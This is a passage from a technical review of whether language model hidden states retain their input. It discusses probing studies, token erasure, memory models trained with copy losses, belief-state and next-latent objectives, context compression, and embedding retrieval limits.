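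Like the fall in the binned estimates that Goldfeld and colleagues criticised, this fall reflects a change in which states lie close together, not a strict loss of information. Voita and colleagues suggested that causal models might be a poor choice for pretraining because their states represent neither the past nor the future well. Researchers adopted causal models anyway, but the pattern Voita and colleagues found in them has partly held up.

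Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear probes on 25 models to predict a word's lexeme, its base form ("walk" for "walked"). The table gives the probes' accuracy on English text at five depths.

| Model | Bottom | 25% | 50% | 75% | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
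| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| BERT Large | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

In the larger causal models, a linear probe can still identify about three quarters of the words from the top layer. It can also identify a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, about 95% of the time at almost any depth. So the last-layer states of all positions together keep much of the text in a form that is easy to read without an exact search like SIPIT. BERT shows no recovery at the top, unlike the masked model of 2019, although the two studies measured different things.

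The decline is uneven in newer models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify the exact token in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built for search. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle, partly recovered later and dropped again near the end. The Gemma, Qwen and Llama rows above also dip and recover, though only slightly for Llama. A low score at a middle layer therefore doesn't necessarily mean the token is lost, since a later layer can make it readable again.

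Training makes the current word harder to recover. When Li and Subramani probed saved versions of Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B from different stages of training, the early versions had the highest lexeme accuracy. The previous token becomes easier to recover with training, so the decline for the current word doesn't show that next-token training pushes out the input as a whole.

### The token before

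A hidden state starts out with no information about earlier tokens, so attention has to bring it in. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) measured how much arrives and how long it stays in a 12-layer Transformer with 92 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables. Linear probes predicted the previous token from each position's hidden state. For comparison, predicting it from only the current token and how often pairs of tokens occur together would give a loss of 5.24 nats.

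| Hidden state | Previous-token loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Untrained Transformer, top layer | 7.11 |
| Trained Transformer, layer 10 | 2.16 |
| Trained Transformer, layer 12 | 3.98 |
| Trained split model, top of the reading stack | 1.95 |

Training made the previous token much easier for the probe to recover. At layer 10, the probe typically gave the correct token a probability of about 12%, compared with 0.5% for guessing from the current token alone. Two layers later, just before the model makes its prediction, this had fallen to about 2%.

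Some of what probes still recover at layer 12 may come from the prediction itself. If the current token is "of" and the state predicts "Liberty", "Statue" is a good guess for the previous token, even if the state no longer stores it separately.

The split model in the last row tests why the previous token fades. It has two stacks of six layers with separate weights. The first stack reads the text, and the second makes the predictions by attending to the first stack's top layer. The model needs the same computation as the ordinary Transformer and has the same number of parameters outside the vocabulary tables, but no prediction comes directly from the top of the reading stack. The previous token stayed readable at that layer, with a loss of 1.95 nats. In a larger version with 12 layers in each stack, the loss in the prediction stack rose from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12.

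This is good evidence for distinguishing the last layer from the layers below it. Both stacks were trained on next-token loss, so the objective alone doesn't make a top-layer state drop the previous token. The token stays readable in the reading stack, where later positions can use that state. It becomes much less readable in the top layer of the ordinary Transformer, which is used for only one prediction. The split model also predicted slightly better, with a loss of 2.80 nats against 2.87.

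### Names and words that lose their pieces

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token, each of the three tokens before it, and the next token. They trained a separate probe for each of these five targets at the embeddings, every layer and the final output, for a total of 170 probes per model.

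On ordinary text, the current and previous tokens gradually became harder to recover in deeper layers, while the next token became easier. At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", accuracy for that token and the previous ones fell sharply in the early layers and was much lower by around layer 10. Earlier research had found that models gather facts about a name at its last token, so one might have expected the state at "Wars" to store "Star". Accuracy fell in the same way at the last token of long words that are split into pieces. Llama 2, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has a relevant meaning on its own.

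Feucht and colleagues call this erasure. They suggest that early layers replace the pieces with a representation of the whole word or name, as if the model had a second vocabulary of larger units. The effect was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names. When a name was a single token, probes recovered the token before it with nearly 100% accuracy.

To find such units in running text, they scored every sequence of *n* tokens by how far the probes' probabilities for the correct tokens fell between layers 1 and 9. Each position contributes two falls, for the tokens one and two places back, and the last position adds a third for its own token. The score is

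$$\psi = \frac{F_{\text{inside}} - F_{\text{before}}}{2n+1}$$

where $F_{\text{inside}}$ is the total fall for tokens inside the sequence and $F_{\text{before}}$ the total for tokens that come before it. A sequence scores highly if its own tokens fade while the tokens before it don't.

One of the highest scores was 0.716, for "storm" split into two tokens. For a two-token word, the score averages five changes in probability, only two of which are for the word's own tokens. Even if both tokens went from certain to impossible, they would contribute only 0.4, so the probabilities of the tokens before the word must have risen by more than 0.5 on average. In this extreme case, the states at the word's two positions became more informative about the preceding text as they became less informative about the word's own tokens, so "erasure" is a misleading name if it suggests that the states were emptied.

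The score is a poor detector of words, though. For Llama 2, it picked out about 1,800 sequences from 500 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 45% were multi-token words or names, but the score found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama 3, only about 5% of the sequences were words or names. Feucht and colleagues point out that Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large, so its larger units may be whole phrases, but nobody has an independent list of these units to check against.

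Later experiments support the explanation more directly. *From Tokens to Words* shows that a model can take the hidden state of a word's last piece as input and treat it as the complete word, so the state must still identify the word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how the pieces combine. They split words that are normally a single token and compared the last piece's state near the top of the network with the state of the intact word.

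In Llama 2 7B, "po" followed by "or" gave nearly the same state as "poor", but the state for "err" followed by "or" was not close to that for "error". The researchers then copied the output of one second-layer attention step from successful cases into failed ones with the same last piece. This closed 53% of the gap to the successful word. The same intervention on ordinary pairs of words had about an eighth of the effect. All twelve models tested combined the pieces within the first 6 to 30% of their layers, roughly where erasure occurs.

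If the state still identifies the word, the pieces can be recovered, because a tokenizer normally splits a given word the same way each time. Anyone who can read "northeastern" from the state can work out that its third piece is "he". A linear probe can do this only if it has learned the spelling of that word, and most of the names and phrases in the tests never occurred in the training text for Feucht and colleagues' probes. Their results therefore show that the pieces stop being separately readable, which is a weaker claim than that the state has lost them.

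### Further back than three tokens

Much less is known about more distant tokens. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) finds that linear probes can identify the subject, verb and object of a sentence with high accuracy from the last-layer state at the full stop. But the probes only distinguish among a fixed set of words, which takes far less information than identifying any token in the vocabulary. The end of a sentence is also a favourable place to look, because knowing who did what to whom helps predict how the next sentence begins.

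*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how varied the hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B are after 1 to 1,024 tokens. At each layer, their entropy rose with the length of the text and then levelled off, at longer lengths in deeper layers. The paper interprets this to mean that each layer has a fixed capacity and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. This interpretation fits the roughly constant number of tokens that Badger's decoders recovered from texts of different lengths. However, entropy measures only how much the states vary, not which tokens they reflect.

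*Chaos in reason* (2026) tracked the distance between the hidden states of two nearly identical runs and found that it fluctuated strongly from token to token. The paper concludes that a single state mainly encodes information local to its own token, and that the full context is spread over the states of many positions. This agrees with the other evidence, but strong fluctuations show only that the local part of a state is large. A smaller part could still carry older text.

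### Reading the next few tokens

A hidden state can also contain information about tokens that the model hasn't produced yet. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to use a single hidden state from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to predict what the model would write after the next token. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the next token is "New" and the target is "York".

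Their best method moved the state into a separate run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, made up of ten vectors that they had optimised to bring out the state's information about later tokens. With a state from layer 14 of 28, GPT-J then produced the right token more than 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing from pairs of tokens that often occur together.

The 48% doesn't measure what the state holds by itself, because GPT-J also received the correct token in between, and "York" is easy to guess after "New". The comparison with pairs only partly corrects for this, since GPT-J has learned much more about language than which pairs are common. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy was 95% where the model's confidence in its next token was at least 90%, but 26% where it was below 30%.

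More recent results suggest that this information covers only the next few tokens. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), linear probes became steadily less accurate as the target token moved further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, their accuracy was indistinguishable from that of guessing by token frequency at every layer of the three models tested.

Knowing the next few tokens is also very different from knowing the input. "The Statue of Liberty stands in" leads to "New York" just as well, so a state that held only the coming words couldn't reveal which landmark the text had named. With GPT-J's vocabulary, the next three tokens contain at most 3 × ln 50,400, or about 32 nats, while a text of 512 tokens at 3 nats per token contains about 1,500. Knowing the next tokens amounts to knowing the input only when the text repeats itself. After the first ten letters of the ten-letter text, for example, a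 state that encoded the next ten would contain the whole input.

### How to misread a probe

Control tasks with random labels are meant to catch probes that succeed by memorising, but they can mislead in testing whether the state keeps the word. At the top of Llama 3 8B, Li and Subramani's lexeme probe scored only 12 percentage points above its control, and they concluded that high lexeme accuracy mostly reflects surface correlations.

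But a probe can predict a random label only by recognising the word it belongs to. The control probe predicted the label correctly 63% of the time at the top layer, which is evidence that the word is readable there. For this question, a better comparison is a guess that uses everything except the information being tested for, like Kim's guess of the previous token from the current one.

A probe can also miss information that a network's state contains. When a probe on Kim's untrained network predicted the previous token, its loss was 7.11 nats, worse than the 5.24 achievable from the current token alone. Yet in exact arithmetic, the untrained state almost surely determines the current token. Linear probes on the trained model's last layer also predicted the *next* token with a loss of 3.69 nats, compared with the model's own 2.87. Kim takes this to mean that linear probes miss part of what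 the model uses. Linearity is probably not the main reason, because the model's own readout from that layer is also linear, apart from a rescaling step. The probes saw far less text than the model did, so they had less chance to find the right map.

Making a probe nonlinear doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The small neural networks that Li and Subramani also tried as probes were only slightly more accurate than linear ones. But all the information had to pass through 64 units, which is few for telling apart thousands of words. With learned prompts, Pal and colleagues used the whole upper half of GPT-J to decode the state, and they recovered considerably more than with linear probes.

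A model may not use the information that a probe can read. Li and Subramani shifted hidden states in the direction that separates one inflection, such as past tense, from other forms. In most models, this changed their own probe's prediction of the inflection at least 98% of the time. Because the result is about the probe's prediction and not the model's next token, it doesn't show that the model relies on that direction.

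Showing that later positions use stored information requires changing the model's internals and measuring its predictions. When Kim disabled the three attention heads in the ordinary Transformer that attend most to the previous token, the average loss rose by 0.10 nats. On tokens that the model could have copied from a pair of tokens seen earlier, it rose by 0.30, compared with only 0.02 when Kim disabled heads that mostly attend elsewhere. Such copying needs a record of which token came before each position. After a second "Anna", the model can find the surname by looking for a position whose previous token was "Anna". Later positions therefore use the record of the previous token, at least in this small model. Nobody has run the same test for the wording of a passage hundreds of tokens back.

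## Training objectives that reward keeping the input

If hidden states hold little of the input because next-token training doesn't reward storing it, training with an objective that does should make them hold more. An ordinary Transformer is a poor test of this because it can look up earlier tokens instead of storing them. Badger therefore trained memory models, whose decoder receives vectors in place of most of the earlier tokens.

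### One vector for 256 tokens

A memory model has an encoder and a decoder. Badger typically splits a text of 1,024 tokens into four chunks of 256. The encoder reads each chunk separately and turns it into one vector. To predict a token in the fourth chunk, the decoder uses the vectors of the first three chunks and the earlier tokens of the fourth. If the decoder has to predict Anna's surname in the fourth chunk and only an earlier chunk gives it, the decoder has to get it from that earlier chunk's vector.

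The encoder can process all four chunks at once because no chunk's vector depends on another chunk. An older design, the recurrent memory transformer, must process the chunks in order, and it trained slightly less efficiently in Badger's tests.

The loss on later chunks also trains the encoder, because the gradient passes back through the vectors. Next-token training can therefore reward the encoder for storing details needed to predict later text.

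### Copying a passage from its vectors

Badger's copy test repeats a passage of 512 tokens. The passage fills two chunks and the copy fills the next two, and only errors in the copy count. At each step the decoder receives the correct earlier tokens of the copy, so even a model that stores nothing should score about as well as it does on ordinary text. A stricter version, the blank copy test, masks these tokens, so the decoder has only the vectors.

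The table gives the accuracy of memory models after different kinds of training. In the blank copying rows, the last column refers to the blank copy test.

| Encoder | Training | Next-token accuracy | Copy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the decoder | Next-token only | 43.15% | 43.65% |
| Trained with the decoder | Next-token and copying | 42.07% | 86.1% |
| Trained with the decoder | Next-token and blank copying | 41.5% | 50.6% |
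| Frozen autoencoder | Next-token only | 42.32% | 42.63% |
| Frozen autoencoder | Next-token and copying | 40.8% | 82.7% |
| Frozen autoencoder | Next-token and blank copying | 40.4% | 52.6% |

After next-token training alone, the model copied about as well as it predicted ordinary text. Adding copying to the training nearly doubled copy accuracy and lowered next-token accuracy by about one percentage point. Judging by Badger's entropy ratios, next-token loss rose by about 0.08 nats per token.

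The combined loss is a simple sum,

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L}(X) + \mathcal{L}(X_{\text{copy}})$$

where $\mathcal{L}(X)$ is the next-token loss on ordinary text and $\mathcal{L}(X_{\text{copy}})$ is the next-token loss on a text that consists of a passage, a marker and the passage again.

Copying is also next-token prediction, on a different text. Badger's explanation rests on the task being many-to-one, but the copy term also maps many inputs to a single token, and it taught the model to reproduce most of the passage. A better explanation is that predictions in ordinary text rarely depend on the exact wording of something hundreds of tokens back. When the text does repeat itself, as in the ten-letter example, next-token training is enough to make a model that can't look back store the wording. Training an ordinary Transformer on copied passages too would probably add much less information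 about the input to its last-token state, because the model could attend to the original passage.

The 86.1% figure overstates what the vectors hold, because the decoder also sees the preceding tokens. The blank copy score of about 51% is closer to what the decoder can read from the vectors alone. It is still far above what Badger's decoders recovered from the last-token states of causal models.

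### Full vectors that the decoder ignores

A low copy score could mean that the encoder stored little, or that the decoder never learned to read what the encoder stored. The second problem occurs in the models with a frozen autoencoder. An autoencoder's vector holds nearly all of a 256-token chunk, but a decoder trained only on next-token prediction with such vectors copied no better than it predicted ordinary text. Even when Badger trained the decoder to copy, the autoencoder's vectors did not help at first. Badger suggests that guessing from the preceding tokens is so much easier than decoding a dense vector that the decoder relies on guessing.

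The remedy was a curriculum, in which the task gets harder in stages:

1. Train an autoencoder and freeze its encoder.
2. Train the decoder on blank copying, where the vectors are its only source.
3. Give it the preceding tokens as well, and continue with ordinary copying.

This worked for autoencoder vectors, but with vectors from an encoder trained on next-token prediction, the decoder learned very little in the blank copying stage. That is better evidence of poor storage than the 43.65%, because the decoder had to use the vectors and had already done so successfully with the autoencoder's. The information was either missing or much harder to read.

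Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *REFRAG*, had a similar problem with a much larger decoder, Llama 2 7B. Their system replaces the passages that a search engine returns with one vector for every 8 or more tokens. Training the decoder directly to use these vectors did not lower its loss, even when the task was to reconstruct the passages. They had to freeze the decoder first and train the encoder on reconstruction, starting with one chunk and gradually adding more. They then unfroze the decoder and trained the system to predict the following paragraph. With 8 tokens per vector, 2,048 tokens of context take up 256 input positions, and the trained system predicted text better than a Llama that used the same number of positions for only the last 256 tokens. An objective that rewards storage is therefore not always enough, because a decoder that already predicts well without the vectors may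 not learn to use them.

The copy training had mixed effects on other tasks. Badger compared two small memory models with frozen encoders, one trained on next-token prediction and the other on the combined loss. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs, the combined-loss model scored 16.5 at completing code, compared with 13.2 for the next-token model, and 3.4 at summarising, compared with 2.9. The two models scored about the same at answering questions about several documents and at finding information. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the combined-loss model scored lower, at 17.2% compared with 18.7%. Badger describes the gains on tasks that depend on the input as notable, but apart from code completion they were less than one point, on scores close to zero. Because the encoders were frozen, the differences come from how well each decoder used its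 vectors, not from what the vectors held.

Retraining an existing model did more damage. Badger used Llama 3.2 1B as the decoder and trained it to copy for 32,000 steps. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 37.8% to 28.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Other scores fell much less or not at all. The model was trained only on copying, so mixing in ordinary text might have prevented some of the damage.

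### When each vector covers fewer tokens

Prakash, Puli and Ranganath (2025), in *Controllably Efficient Language Models*, present the strongest evidence that a memory model can work without a copy loss. Badger calls their architecture nearly identical to the memory Transformer. They trained their model only to predict the next token, on 15 billion tokens of educational web pages, and it learned to retrieve details from its vectors surprisingly well.

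The main difference is chunk size. Their model has one vector for every 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens, and a single network learns all four settings because training picks one at random at each step. It is also much larger than Badger's, with about 970 million parameters. Each vector has 2,048 numbers, or 512 per token for the smallest chunks and 64 for the largest. Badger's memory models with 512-number vectors had two numbers per token.

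The table gives accuracy on three tests of recall. In SWDE, the model has to find facts in web pages. In the other two, a seven-token number or a random 32-token code is hidden in a text of about 4,000 tokens, and the model has to give it at the end.

| Tokens per vector | SWDE | Hidden number | Hidden code | Hidden code, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.1% | 96.0% | 46.5% | 97.1% |
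| 8 | 38.2% | 91.0% | 47.3% | 97.0% |
| 16 | 27.5% | 70.0% | 3.8% | 94.2% |
| 32 | 13.2% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary Transformer | 43.4% | 43.0% | 19.8% | not tested |

With 4 tokens per vector, the memory model did better than an ordinary Transformer on all three tests. The ordinary Transformer had only 260 million parameters, so this doesn't show that vectors are better than tokens. But a random code can't be guessed from the rest of the text, so a model that reproduces it nearly half the time must have kept it in its vectors. Only next-token loss had trained the model to do this, so next-token training can produce vectors rich in information.

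The results for larger chunks agree better with Badger. With 32 tokens per vector, the model never reproduced the code, and Badger's chunks are eight times that length. So the dispute is largely about how much text each vector has to cover.

The last column helps explain the decline. Prakash and colleagues continued training on examples of the hidden-code task, with the loss applied only to the answer. With 16 tokens per vector, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 94.2%. The vectors were clearly wide enough, and the loss was still next-token loss, but every training text now required the details. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the encoder had not been putting the right information into its vectors. That is plausible, but the fine-tuning may also have taught the decoder to find information that was already there, as happened with Badger's autoencoder vectors.

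With 32 tokens per vector, accuracy stopped at 64.3%, which Prakash and colleagues take as a sign of a practical limit on what one vector can learn to hold. The vector's width is unlikely to be the reason, because Badger's Transformer autoencoder stored eight times as many tokens in a vector a quarter as wide. Longer fine-tuning, or a loss on every token of the chunk instead of only the answer, might raise accuracy.

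In another of their experiments, a memory model with 8 tokens per vector reached a perplexity of 20.7, compared with 21.2 for an ordinary Transformer. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) But its average recall score was lower, at 19.8 compared with the Transformer's 23.8. Training only to minimise the average loss therefore does little to favour the model with better recall.

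### Asking for more than the next token

Requiring a hidden state to predict further ahead can also make it hold more. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next *n* tokens at every position. A shared network computes a hidden state, and *n* separate heads each predict one of those tokens from it.

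They explain the effect with two future tokens, *X* and then *Y*. Ordinary training at the position before *X* concerns only the entropy of *X*, which splits into two parts:

$$H(X) = H(X\mid Y) + I(X;Y)$$

Training on both tokens concerns

$$H(X) + H(Y) = H(X\mid Y) + 2\,I(X;Y) + H(Y\mid X)$$

The last term appears again at the next position, so the real change is that the information *X* and *Y* share now counts twice. If the next word determines how the sentence continues, the model gets more reward for predicting it correctly than for predicting a word that doesn't affect what follows. Earlier input matters only to the extent that it helps with these predictions.

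The benefits depended on the task and the size of the model. At 13 billion parameters, models trained to predict several tokens solved 12% more problems on one programming benchmark and 17% more on another than comparable next-token models. On multiple-choice tests of language, 7-billion-parameter models trained to predict two tokens did no better than the next-token model, and those trained to predict four did slightly worse.

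Gloeckle and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the question of keeping the input. They gave characters in children's stories random two-token names and tested whether models could complete a name that had already occurred. Among models with up to 30 million parameters, those trained to predict two tokens at once were much better at this, but the advantage had disappeared at 100 million. Predicting further ahead seems to have helped small models learn to retrieve information from earlier positions, which is different from storing it in one vector. Each prediction head is itself a Transformer layer with its own attention, so it can also retrieve information from those positions.

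Even if all the heads had to read from a single vector, it could leave out information about the future. Suppose the next two letters are equally likely to be AA or BB in one context, and equally likely to be AB or BA in another. In both contexts, each letter on its own is equally likely to be A or B, so separate heads make the same predictions. The two contexts can therefore share a vector even though the possible pairs differ. Hu and colleagues prove that multi-token prediction does not guarantee a belief state, which would contain everything in the past that helps predict the entire future.

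Their Belief State Transformer does guarantee this if its predictions are perfect. One encoder reads the beginning of a text, and another reads the end backwards. The model uses the two resulting vectors to predict the token after the beginning and the token before the end. Training covers all combinations of beginnings and ends, including an empty end.

This is enough because the model can work backward through the text using only the vector for the beginning and an empty end. It first predicts the last token, then uses that token as the new end to predict the one before it, and so on back to the beginning. The vector for the beginning never changes, so it must contain all the information about the future that the beginning provides. In the example with the texts ACA and BCB, the model has to predict the last letter after seeing only the first, so it can no longer give "A" and "B" the same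 state.

*Next-latent prediction*, which Teoh and colleagues propose, reaches the same guarantee more cheaply. A small extra network *f* learns to predict the next last-layer hidden state from the current one and the next token:

$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

Training penalises the distance between $\hat{h}_{t+1}$ and the hidden state that the Transformer computes. If both this prediction and the next-token prediction are perfect, one can generate the rest of the text from $h_t$ alone by repeatedly drawing a token and computing the next state with *f*. Recurrent networks work this way by design, so they have to carry information forward in their state. The objective gives Transformers the same need, which attention otherwise removes.

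The table compares these demands for the ten-letter text by giving the minimum number of bits about the original letters that the last-token state must hold for perfect performance. The row for four tokens assumes that all the heads read directly from that state.

| Objective | After 10 tokens | After 15 tokens | After 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Next four tokens | 8 | 8 | 0 |
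| Belief State Transformer or next-latent prediction | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Reconstructing the input from the state | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Only reconstruction rewards keeping the past for its own sake. The other objectives let the model drop each letter once no prediction needs it.

Experiments with taxi routes fit this pattern. Teoh and colleagues trained Transformers on turn-by-turn descriptions of trips through Manhattan and measured the effective number of dimensions in which the last-layer states varied. This number was 160.1 after ordinary training and 52.7 with next-latent prediction. When two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the model with next-latent prediction gave identical directions from there in 71% of cases, compared with 65% after ordinary training. The directions from an intersection to a destination don't depend on how the taxi reached the intersection,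 so a model that represents the map better can discard the earlier route. Lower dimension doesn't prove that the states lost the route, but the objective didn't reward spreading it over more dimensions.

Better use of the input also doesn't always require storing more of it. In a path-finding task, the model receives the connections of a star-shaped graph, a start and a goal, and must write out the path between them. Next-token models learn to pick an arm at random and follow it, so with five arms they succeed about one time in five. The goal is in the prompt, where they could look it up at any time, so they fail because they haven't learned to do that. The Belief State Transformer solved all three kinds of graph that Hu and colleagues tried. With larger graphs and a fixed set of 200,000 examples, it also began to fail, while next-latent prediction still solved nearly every graph.

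The gains on ordinary text have been modest. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Next-latent prediction raised perplexity from 10.52 to between 10.83 and 10.88, an increase in loss of about 0.03 nats. The average benchmark score was 58.8 or 59.2, depending on how far ahead the model predicted, compared with 58.8 without next-latent prediction. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, linear probes could predict tokens up to 20 places ahead better from the states of a model trained with next-latent prediction than from those of an ordinary model. These experiments don't measure how much of the input's wording the states hold.

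### Whether to store everything

*Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues against training by reconstruction, because a vector that keeps every token uses some of its capacity on tokens that nobody will ask about. An autoencoder has to reproduce every "the" and comma as faithfully as a name or a date, although a question is much more likely to be about the name or date.

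Their system picks one token out of every 15 and uses those positions to gather information from the whole passage. They trained it first to predict the text that follows a passage, with no reconstruction loss, and then to answer questions. The table gives the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, on question sets of the kinds used in training.

| System | Reconstruction loss | F1 |
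|---|---|---|
| ICAE | Yes | 44.5 |
| EPL | Yes | 51.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | No | 55.0 |
| Full text, no compression | Not needed | 71.5 |

The comparison with EPL, the strongest of the older systems, doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the new system also has a different architecture. In a separate test on two of the question sets, removing the new system's ability to look both forwards and backwards in the passage lowered F1 by 2.6 points, so the architecture could account for much of the 3.5-point lead. Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence by reporting that their system works best without the reconstruction loss. The system stores keys and values from every layer at the chosen positions, so it can hold far more than a single vector can.

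The last row limits what either side can conclude, because all the compressed systems lost much of the accuracy that the full text allows, whether or not they trained on reconstruction. Training on questions also rewarded keeping the kinds of detail needed for the test, but Badger's case for full storage is about situations where nobody knows what a later task will need.

Other work supports training for both reconstruction and prediction. *When Less is More* (2026) describes a compression loss that combines exact reconstruction of a passage with prediction of what follows. The paper treats any departure from the original wording as lost information. *CCF* (2025) reports that its system had the most faithful reconstructions and the lowest language-modelling loss among the systems it compared. The same system can therefore be good at both storage and prediction, but a better architecture could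 have produced both, so the result doesn't show that one caused the other.

There is also a middle course. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) considered two losses for compressing old hidden states. One reconstructs the states themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}^{ae} = \|\text{old} - g(\text{compressed})\|$$

where *g* is a learned decoder. The other only requires attention to return the same results from the compressed states as from the originals. A survey, *Efficient Transformers* (2020), describes the two as lossless and lossy reconstruction. The lossy version can drop whatever attention doesn't read. It is a sensible compromise if the model's present queries resemble its future ones, but it can't protect a detail that nothing has asked for yet.

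In Badger's experiments, requiring full storage made next-token prediction only slightly worse. The combined loss raised prediction loss by 0.08 nats per token in a small model, while blank copying, which requires more from the vectors, raised it by about 0.14. Nobody has measured whether the increase is smaller in larger models, which have wider vectors.

### Search with one vector per document

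Search systems that represent each chunk of text by one vector often miss relevant documents, and Badger attributes this to vectors that contain too little of their text. If a document lists fifty things that Jon likes, its vector must hold all fifty so that a query about any of them can find the document.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit of a different kind. Suppose there are *n* documents, and for every possible set of *k* documents there should be some query that ranks exactly those *k* on top. The score of a document is the dot product of its vector with the query's, and all vectors have length 1. If the *k* documents must score at least 2γ higher than all others, the vectors need a dimension of at least

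$$d \ge \frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof is a packing argument. Two queries that require different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All these balls fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, which can hold only a limited number of them.

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for pairs of documents, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The bound comes from comparing vectors by a single dot product, so it applies whatever the vectors contain, even if each one stores its document perfectly.

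The two explanations are compatible, but the limit on dimension can't account for every failure. Weller and colleagues also optimised the vectors directly, without any text or encoder, until every pair of documents had a matching query. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that vectors of 512 numbers could handle about 500,000 documents this way. Leading search models do badly on LIMIT, a test Weller and colleagues built from simple questions such as who likes apples. The test covers every pair from a small number of documents. Given enough dimensions, vectors that solve such a task exist, so the encoders must be failing to produce them, possibly for the reason Badger gives.

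Storing more text in the vectors before training them for search may not help. Badger started with a mixer autoencoder and found that a new decoder could recover 77% of the tokens in 512-token texts from its vectors. He then trained the autoencoder's encoder to match related texts. Afterwards, a decoder recovered only 5.5% of the tokens, about the same as for an encoder that had started from next-token training. Training the encoder to match texts evidently removed most of the wording from the vectors or made it unreadable. Adding a reconstruction loss during search training would show whether one vector can both support search and retain the text.
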